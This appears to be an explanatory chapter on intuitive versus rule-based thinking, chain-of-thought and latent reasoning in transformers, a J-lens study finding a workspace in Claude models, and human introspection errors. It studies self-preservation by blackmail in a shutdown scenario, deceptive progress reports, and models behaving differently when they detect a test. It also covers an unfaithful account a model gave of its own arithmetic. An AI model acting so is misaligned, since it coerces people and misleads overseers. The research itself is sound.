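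Imagined symbols are harder to re-examine than written ones. In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg had people memorise a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People who had seen only one of the animals couldn't find the other in their mental image, but they could find it once they drew the figure from memory. Later experimenters got some people to find the second animal in their mental image by giving them hints. Paper therefore not only extends memory but also lets a person inspect a result again and interpret it in a new way.

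Inner speech is another substitute for paper. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that people can give themselves instructions and respond as if someone else had spoken. The words express only part of a much richer interpretation, but that part becomes input that influences the next thought.

### Two systems in psychology

Psychologists make a similar division. Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason proposed two kinds of reasoning process in the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman made the names System 1 and System 2 famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

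System 1 is fast and automatic, like the intuitive processor, while System 2 is slow and limited to a few things at a time, like the rule interpreter. In both accounts, practice can turn slow steps into fast ones. Steven Sloman's 1996 version is the closest to Smolensky's account because it contrasts an associative system with a rule-based one.

Other versions differ from his. In 2013, Evans and Keith Stanovich defined the slow kind of process by its use of working memory and ability to consider hypothetical situations, rather than by verbal rules. Working out whether a sofa will fit through a door can be slow and deliberate without involving any sentence. Smolensky's theory can cover some such cases, because he allowed rules in other notations, such as musical notation. But it doesn't obviously account for System 2's other functions, such as resisting an impulse.

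Fast answers can also be logical. In 2017, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer reasoning problems immediately, under time pressure and with something else to remember, and then let them reconsider. Most people who ended up with the right answer had given it the first time. This result fits Smolensky's account, in which expert intuition is usually right, but it is a problem for versions of dual-process theory in which System 2 has to correct System 1's mistakes.

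David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that there may not be two systems, because properties such as being fast, unintentional and unconscious often occur separately. This is less of a problem for Smolensky's theory, in which both virtual machines run on the same network and a task can be partly automatic. Dual-process theories classify kinds of thinking, but most don't explain how neurons could carry out the slow kind.

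### Written steps in a language model

A *chain of thought*, the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, is the closest machine equivalent to working on paper. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the method in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers have since trained models to produce long chains without examples. The model generates the chain one token at a time:

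P(chain) = P(c₁ | question) × P(c₂ | question, c₁) × P(c₃ | question, c₁, c₂) × …

Each *c* is a token. Many units contribute to its probability, as they did for "basketball" and "Austin", but the program then picks a single token and discards the alternatives. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the choice conveys at most 17 bits of information, while the activation vector it comes from may contain thousands of numbers.

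The model then reads the token back as a vector. A written chain of reasoning is therefore also a path through the space of input vectors, as *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) points out. Each step in the path must be the vector of a token. The sequence consists of symbols, but the model selects and interprets each one through distributed computation.

A language model uses the text it writes as a person uses paper to work through a problem. Another copy of the model, given only the text so far, could take over partway through the chain and would assign the same probabilities to the next token. The model reuses vectors it has stored for earlier tokens, but it could recompute them from the text. Being able to continue from the text does not establish whether the written steps reveal how the model reached its answer.

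### Why written steps add power

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 people and says who each one passes a parcel to. If Ann has the parcel first, the simplest way to find who has it after 1,000 passes is to look up one name after another, which takes 1,000 steps.

A network in which all positions can read one another can do this faster. In one round, it works out who will have each person's parcel two passes later. In the next, it combines these results to look four passes ahead, and after ten rounds it can look 1,024 ahead. But a network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of rounds, so this method fails if the chain of passes is long enough. If a language model writes down each name, each run through its layers has to do only one lookup, however long the list is.

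The formal results compare transformers with logic circuits. *TC⁰* is the class of problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. A majority gate switches on when more than half of its inputs are on, much like a threshold unit. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that such circuits can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, such a transformer therefore can't tell in general whether two points in a network are connected unless it writes down intermediate steps.

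Written steps lift this limit because each token can record the result of one gate. In the "exclusive or" network with both inputs on, a model could write 1 for the "or" unit, 1 for the "and" unit and then 0 for the output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate a circuit of about *T* gates by writing *T* tokens. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that with a polynomial number of steps, a somewhat idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

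According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Adding layers at that rate lets it do more, including deciding whether two points are connected. Widening a fixed number of layers probably doesn't help, unless the width grows impractically fast. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff for questions made up of smaller questions. A transformer can answer them by writing a number of tokens proportional to the input length, or without writing anything if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of that length.

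*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind all these results. The input can grow without limit while the number of layers and attention heads stays the same, and numerical precision usually grows with the logarithm of the input length. Real models have limits on both input length and precision, so the theorems can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will fail. Most of the claims about what transformers can't do also assume that some problems an ordinary computer can solve quickly are outside TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Some newer results on the limits of narrow transformers don't need that assumption.

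The theorems also concern what some set of weights could compute, not whether training will find those weights. Long multiplication, for example, is in TC⁰ because a circuit can compute all the digit products at once and add them in a fixed number of layers. A transformer with the right weights could therefore multiply without writing anything down. Yet in 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-2 Small, trained in the usual way to give only the answer, couldn't learn to multiply numbers of more than four digits. When they trained it with written steps and gradually removed the steps, it multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. This closely resembles Smolensky's account of practice, in which a task begins as a series of explicit steps and ends up encoded in the weights.

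*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps helped only on benchmarks based on *P-complete* problems, which are the least likely to have a fast parallel solution, and not on tasks in TC⁰. That fits the theory, but the multiplication results show that it can't be a general rule, because steps can also help when a parallel solution exists and the model hasn't learned it.

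### Reasoning in continuous vectors

If written steps help because the output returns as input, words may not be necessary. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds back a vector instead of a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

h = F(question, earlier vectors), next input = g(h)

*F* is the transformer, *h* is its final activation vector at the current position, and *g* either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation to it. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in words.

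A vector can represent several possibilities at once, such as a mixture of two routes through a maze, while a token names only one. In 2025, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can use such mixtures to search all routes from a starting point in parallel. The number of vectors it needs is at most the largest number of links separating any two points. The best known method with written tokens needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

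Shibo Hao and colleagues tested the idea with a method called Coconut, published in 2025. They trained GPT-2 on written steps, then replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time. The table gives its accuracy on school mathematics problems and on a logic task that requires finding a path through a set of statements. In the last column, the model had the same gradual training but received blank "pause" tokens instead of its own vectors.

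| Task | Answer only | Written steps | Vectors | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Finding a path | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% |

On mathematics, the vectors did better than blank tokens but worse than written steps. On the path task they did much better than written steps, but blank tokens did almost as well, so most of the improvement must have come from the training schedule rather than from parallel search. Zhenyi Shen and colleagues' CODI, also from 2025, trains a model to match its own written reasoning with vectors. At the scale of GPT-2, it roughly equalled written steps on the mathematics problems while using about a third as many steps. Vectors can therefore replace written steps in a small model, at least on fairly easy problems.

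It is less clear what the vectors do. Yuyi Zhang and colleagues reported in December 2025 that disturbing Coconut's vectors affected its answers much less than disturbing written tokens did. A vector may also resemble an intermediate result without the model ever using it, so *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* relies on causal tests of Coconut and CODI. Some vectors are readable, however. *MUX* (2026) cites work by Dilgren and Wiegreffe that translates them into vocabulary tokens, and reports that a readable vector is a sign that the reasoning is correct.

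Short chains may not require continuous vectors either. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that a model can gain the same efficiency with abstract tokens, which are discrete but don't spell out the reasoning in ordinary language. Written steps are usually both discrete and in words, but these tokens separate the two properties.

Discrete tokens help when a calculation must be exact. Choosing a token removes small errors before they accumulate, just as a slightly crooked 7 on paper still counts as a 7. But if the model chooses the wrong token, the result is a complete mistake that it has to detect and correct later. Discrete tokens therefore suit multiplication better than search, which benefits more from keeping several options open.

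Latent reasoning still depends on written reasoning for its training, much as the children with the imagined abacus first had to learn the steps in an external form. Coconut and CODI both start from written steps, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) trains its latent model on written chains. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual replacement of written steps, Coconut's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 14.4%, lower than when the model gave only an answer.

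## Conscious access and the small part of network activity that can be reported

Someone working out 47 × 36 on paper can say that they are carrying a 4, but not how they recognised the 7. In Smolensky's terms, the conscious rule interpreter carries the 4 and the intuitive processor recognises the 7. Most of what a brain computes is as hard to report as how it recognises a digit. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models also have a small set of representations they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of activity they can't.

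The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in 1995. *Access consciousness* is the availability of information for report, reasoning and control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, such as what a toothache is like. In *blindsight*, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess where an object is with better-than-chance accuracy. Visual information affects their guesses, but they don't have access to it in Block's sense.

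Block thinks that people can also have experiences without full access to them. In 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people 12 letters in three rows. They could name only about four. But when a tone just after the display indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. About nine letters must therefore have been available when the display ended. Block concludes that people saw more than they could report. His critics reply that people may have seen only vague letter-like shapes until the tone directed their attention. Researchers can test for access by observing what a person or machine can do, but they have no agreed test for felt experience.

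### Coalitions that compete for access

In *A Framework for Consciousness* (2003), Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that what a person is conscious of at any moment corresponds to a winning coalition of neurons. Attention can favour one coalition over others. These coalitions work much like Hinton's, but Hinton's can stand for any concept, whether or not the person is aware of it.

One source of evidence is binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although the input stays the same. In the 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to signal which picture they saw. In a late visual area, the activity of about 90% of the relevant neurons changed with the reported picture, compared with about 20% in the earliest visual area of the cortex. Two competing coalitions of neurons whose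 responses weaken with use would produce this alternation.

Global workspace theory also describes what happens to information that wins the competition. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. People can report what they are conscious of because speech processors receive the broadcast too. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections, especially in the frontal and parietal regions.

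In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe entry into the workspace as *ignition*. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through much of the brain. A stimulus too weak to cause ignition produces a limited wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either result.

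Four units can show how mutual excitation causes such a jump. Suppose their thresholds are 1, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7. All four receive the same outside input, and each active unit adds 1 to the input of the others. At an outside input of 0.9, no unit switches on. At 1.0, the first switches on and raises the others' input to 2, which activates the second. The third then receives 3 and switches on, which raises the fourth's input to 4 and activates it too. Without the connections, only the first unit would have switched on. Once active, the group stays on until the outside input falls below 0.7, so it can outlast the rise in input that started it.

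Workspace theory remains disputed. A major rival is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure instead of its function. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a study of 256 participants that tested predictions from both theories. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, but the researchers found little sign of one. They also found less information about some features of the pictures in the prefrontal cortex than workspace theory predicted. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find.

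### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from reportability, which psychologists commonly use as a sign of conscious access. They identified the directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce particular words, then tested whether those directions had the other properties of a workspace.

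Suppose we slightly change a model's running vector at one layer and one token. The change affects the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is nearly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* records how each number in the first vector affects each number in the last. The Jacobian for a single text mixes a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

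J = average of ∂(final vector at token t′) / ∂(vector at this layer at token t), for t′ ≥ t

Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every passage, while another raises it by 3 in one passage out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.3 and 0.03, so the method favours the first. To read an activation vector *h*, the researchers compute

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

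*W* is the model's own matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token, *norm* rescales the vector, and *softmax* turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called a *J-lens vector*.

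An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer. When a question had the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but on two-step questions, ablating its direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions.

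A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can describe any activation vector. The *J-space* is narrower. It contains only the vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + remainder

Each *v* is a J-lens vector, and each *a* is how much of that vector is present. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance, and they account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activation vectors.

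### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these word-like vectors affect reasoning by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. If *s* is the amount of the spider vector in *h* and *a* is the amount of the ant vector, the intervention exchanges the two:

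new h = h + (a − s) × v(spider) + (s − a) × v(ant)

The swap left everything outside those two directions unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. As in the Dallas example, this is evidence of an unspoken intermediate step, but here the researchers changed a single word vector for each concept.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement concepts at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer implied by the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The spider vector might already contain some of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model uses the concept to find the answer.

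These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect reasoning, but the rest of the model's activity might do so just as well. To compare the two, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of each vector carried only about 10–15% of its variance. Swapping this part produced the answer implied by the new concept on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its original level, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

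For verbal report, the difference was larger. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. When the researchers replaced the item it had chosen, the replacement reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials with the J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-space part of an independently measured concept, and 5% with the rest of that concept. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance. Some difference was likely because the method selects directions by their effect on words. The two-step questions provide stronger evidence, since selecting directions for their effect on speech doesn't guarantee that the model uses them for silent reasoning.

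An arithmetic example shows that the model operates on these vectors and doesn't simply output the corresponding words. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different results because the model had different operations left to perform at each stage. Replacing 17 or 4 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

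In workspace theory, many processors can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for the number words.

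The researchers also used training to test the link between speech and silent reasoning. They taught Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model's score. The training had therefore changed the model's uninterrupted behaviour mostly through those vectors, though on a second test of deception the ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

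### What continues without the J-space

If the J-space resembles a workspace, routine processing should be able to continue without it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and its answer when asked for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that the model is using it.

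In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. The model has to track line length to break lines in the right place. While it continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When asked for the length, it answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it. The count was available in every case, but the model used the J-space only to report it or apply a new operation to it.

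A broader ablation removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token in a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, or finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have carried.

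Some of these results don't match the ordinary idea of what is automatic. People often have to deliberate over multiple-choice questions, for example. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define automatic processing in a language model as whatever continues without the J-space, but they can't yet predict which tasks will continue. That definition would also make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The Spanish and line-length experiments avoid this problem because they compare tasks that use the same information in different ways.

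Another experiment resembles a test of conscious control in people. The model was given a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the France vector in the early part of the J-space's range left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when asked for a different country. Deliberately avoiding the answer therefore depended on an early representation that giving the answer did not require.

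The J-space also contains things that the model could say but doesn't, or hasn't said yet. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", but the model's reply didn't mention the results. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. When the researchers ablated the vectors for these words, the share of responses whose written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model had therefore recognised that the scenario was artificial, which it usually went on to say, and this had affected what it did.

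When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used many words for thoughts and feelings. Ablating the most active J-space contents made its account more mechanical, though still coherent. Ablation had the same effect when the model described how another person might feel on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so this result doesn't show that the model is reporting experiences of its own.

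### Capacity and ignition in a stack of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space behaves like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. There, J-lens readouts often contain abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly meaningless, and in the last few they mainly predict the next token. The early layers may contain nothing reportable, or the lens may be failing to read them.

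The J-space can hold fewer separate ideas than the figure of 25 active vectors suggests. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at any one point, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, many animal words appeared almost at once, including some that the model hadn't reached yet. The vectors apparently represented a shared category. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few items.

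The researchers also tested whether silent tasks compete by giving the model two at once while it copied a sentence. When it had to concentrate on two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token. When it had to concentrate on one topic and work out 3² − 2, the topic and the answer rarely appeared together. If either was present at a token, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only silent task. This is some evidence of a limit on active computation, but much weaker evidence of a limit on holding topics in mind.

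To test for something like ignition, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, varying the proportions from all one country to all the other. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the mixture smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. For the most ambiguous mixtures, activity in the middle layers usually favoured one country clearly, and which one depended on the sentence. The J-space became sharply divided before the rest of the activity did.

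A stack of layers can produce a sharp switch without the loops that cause it in a brain. Suppose a mixture favours one country by odds of 1.5 to 1, and each of three layers squares the odds. The odds become 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6 to 1, so the favoured country's share rises from 60% to 96%. The layers amplify a small difference until it is decisive, but no group of units keeps itself active, as one does in the four-unit example of ignition. The experiment therefore provides evidence for a threshold, but not for self-sustaining activity.

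The model's weights also favour J-space contents. In the middle layers, blocks of ordinary units amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents between tokens. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept, such as lightning, while the model read the user's message, then asked it to report any implanted thought. Ablating the top 1% of these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating other heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. The resemblance to a global broadcast is incomplete, though, because only later layers and later tokens can receive the information.

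### How workspace theorists and others responded

Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a landmark finding and see close parallels with the human global workspace. The J-space's contents are reportable and selective, many parts of the model can use them, and they matter more for flexible reasoning than for routine work. The J-space also emerged in training without being designed. Dehaene and Naccache are two of the main developers of global workspace theory, so they have an interest in seeing it apply to machines, but they also describe important differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

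In their first draft, they said that the evidence didn't establish ignition and proposed tests with graded and ambiguous stimuli. They thought that 25 concepts might exceed the capacity of human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They softened both points after Gurnee and colleagues added the experiments with mixtures, lists and simultaneous tasks. They accepted that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation and holds only a few coherent ideas, but they still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

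A key remaining difference is that transformers lack sustained recurrent activity. Loops keep the human workspace active even when a person is resting. A transformer computes only when someone runs it, and each pass goes in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache mention two features that may reduce this difference: successive layers can carry out successive steps, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The model also differs in having no body and no lasting memory of a conversation in its weights.

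They disagree with Block about what remains to be explained. In their view, being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, and the supposed extra problem of felt experience will disappear once scientists understand how the brain processes conscious information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on felt experience. Someone who accepts Block's distinction could accept every experiment on the J-space and still doubt that Claude feels anything. If they were already confident that Claude has no experiences, they could even treat the results as evidence against the workspace theory of consciousness. Intervening on J-lens vectors cannot settle how access relates to experience.

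Anthropic invited two further commentaries and published all three in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed four requirements for a global workspace: specialised systems working in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast to all those systems, and attention that lets the workspace consult them in turn. The J-space experiments provide evidence for limited capacity and some form of broadcast, but Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules.

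The third commentary, by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication matters because Anthropic's researchers obtained their main results on the company's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The researchers have also released their code and prompts, so others can test the remaining claims on open models.

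### Words that are not yet sentences

The J-space has some features of a symbol system. Only a few vectors are strongly active at once, most correspond to words or parts of words, and the model can use the same vector for "France" in several operations. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that we would expect such sparse, sharply peaked activity from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They connect this to their view that human conscious thought uses a quasi-symbolic language.

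But the units that carry the J-space's contents also carry everything else in the residual stream, as in other cases of superposition, so the J-space isn't a separate symbolic component. Its contents are also graded. Doubling the strength of a swap raised its success rate, whereas a rule that recognises a symbol by its form either applies or doesn't.

The method also makes the contents look more word-like than they may be. The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can only describe activity with single tokens. In the email test, it showed "black" where the relevant concept was "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues partly overcame this by averaging the model's activity just before it would say a given word, including words of several tokens. Using these averages to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which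 the vectors for the first parts of their names couldn't do. However, averaging sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer too early.

Neither method shows how concepts combine. A lens output of "John", "Mary" and "loves" doesn't show who loves whom, so it leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about structure. The model may bind these concepts in a way that the lens can't detect, perhaps with the kinds of codes that other researchers have found for roles and positions.

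It is also uncertain whether accessible representations have to resemble words. People can consciously imagine a shape or a movement without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models tend to use word-like representations because they mostly read and write text, and that models which also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If they do, the J-space's word-like form would result from what these models are trained to produce rather than from a requirement of deliberate reasoning.

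## Whether stated reasons match the computation that produced the answer

Even when a language model can put a representation into words, it may be unable to describe how it computed that representation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. But when Anthropic's researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

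### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out what the features in the attribution graph respond to, the researchers recorded their activity at the equals sign for 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Each of the two paths has several steps:

| Path | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
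| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 for any estimate between 90 and 100.

The researchers recorded the activity of these features, the words of the explanation, and the effects of interventions, such as the one that changed the answer to 98. They also computed a graph for the conversation in which the model gave the explanation, and found the same features behind "95" there. A difference in method between the bare sum and the conversation therefore can't explain the mismatch.

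The claim that these features make up the whole method is an inference, because this graph, like others made with the technique of Ameisen and colleagues, misses some of the computation. A carrying step could be among the missing parts, though the two paths can account for the answer without one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. This inference is plausible, but a graph traced back from "95" can't test it, because the model gave the explanation later.

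The answers alone would not have revealed the difference. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a system that combines a last digit of 5 with a rough estimate of 89. Haiku's explanation correctly proves that the sum is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got there.

### People who misreport causes

Dehaene and Naccache compare the addition case with experiments in which people give false accounts of their own thinking, though they say the evidence for a similar gap in the J-space is still limited. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic review of the human evidence. In one of its experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, some chosen to influence a later answer. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average share of target answers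 from 10% to 20%. When asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

In another experiment, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly. People also tended to prefer the rightmost item when 378 of them compared four different nightgowns.

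People can even reverse cause and effect. Students who watched an interview with a cold, intolerant teacher mostly found his accent irritating, while most of those who saw him behave warmly liked it. The first group said his accent had lowered their opinion of him, but the experiment showed that their opinion had affected how they rated his accent.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. Most people didn't think of turning one cord into a pendulum until Maier casually set it swinging, after which they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was no help. All the people in this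 group credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements from general beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than observing them. In an experiment that supports this, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted almost the same effect. If those who read the description had observed its effect on them, their reports should have been more accurate than the other students' guesses.

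An inference of this kind can also be right. If Haiku did carry the 1, its explanation would be true, but it could still have come from imitating other explanations. So to show that a person or a model has access to its own process, researchers need cases where the usual explanation would be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. Their experiments also compare groups, so they don't show which individuals were influenced. If the word pairs raise the share of target answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway, and their reasons may have been correct. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stockings experiment misunderstand what introspection is about.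 A person who says that one pair seemed softer may be describing that impression accurately without knowing that the pair's position produced it.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual reports by showing 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and they detected no more than 26% of the swaps even when later reports were included. The researchers called this failure *choice blindness* and found it just as common when the two faces looked less alike.

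In choice blindness experiments with faces, participants choose a picture and the experimenter secretly swaps it for another. Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair, which can't have been their original reason. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when they were holding a picture of a solemn woman. Choice blindness therefore shows that people sometimes invent reasons, but not that they always do. According to *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, many participants still miss such swaps when experimenters take attention, engagement and social effects into account.

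### Reports that people give while working

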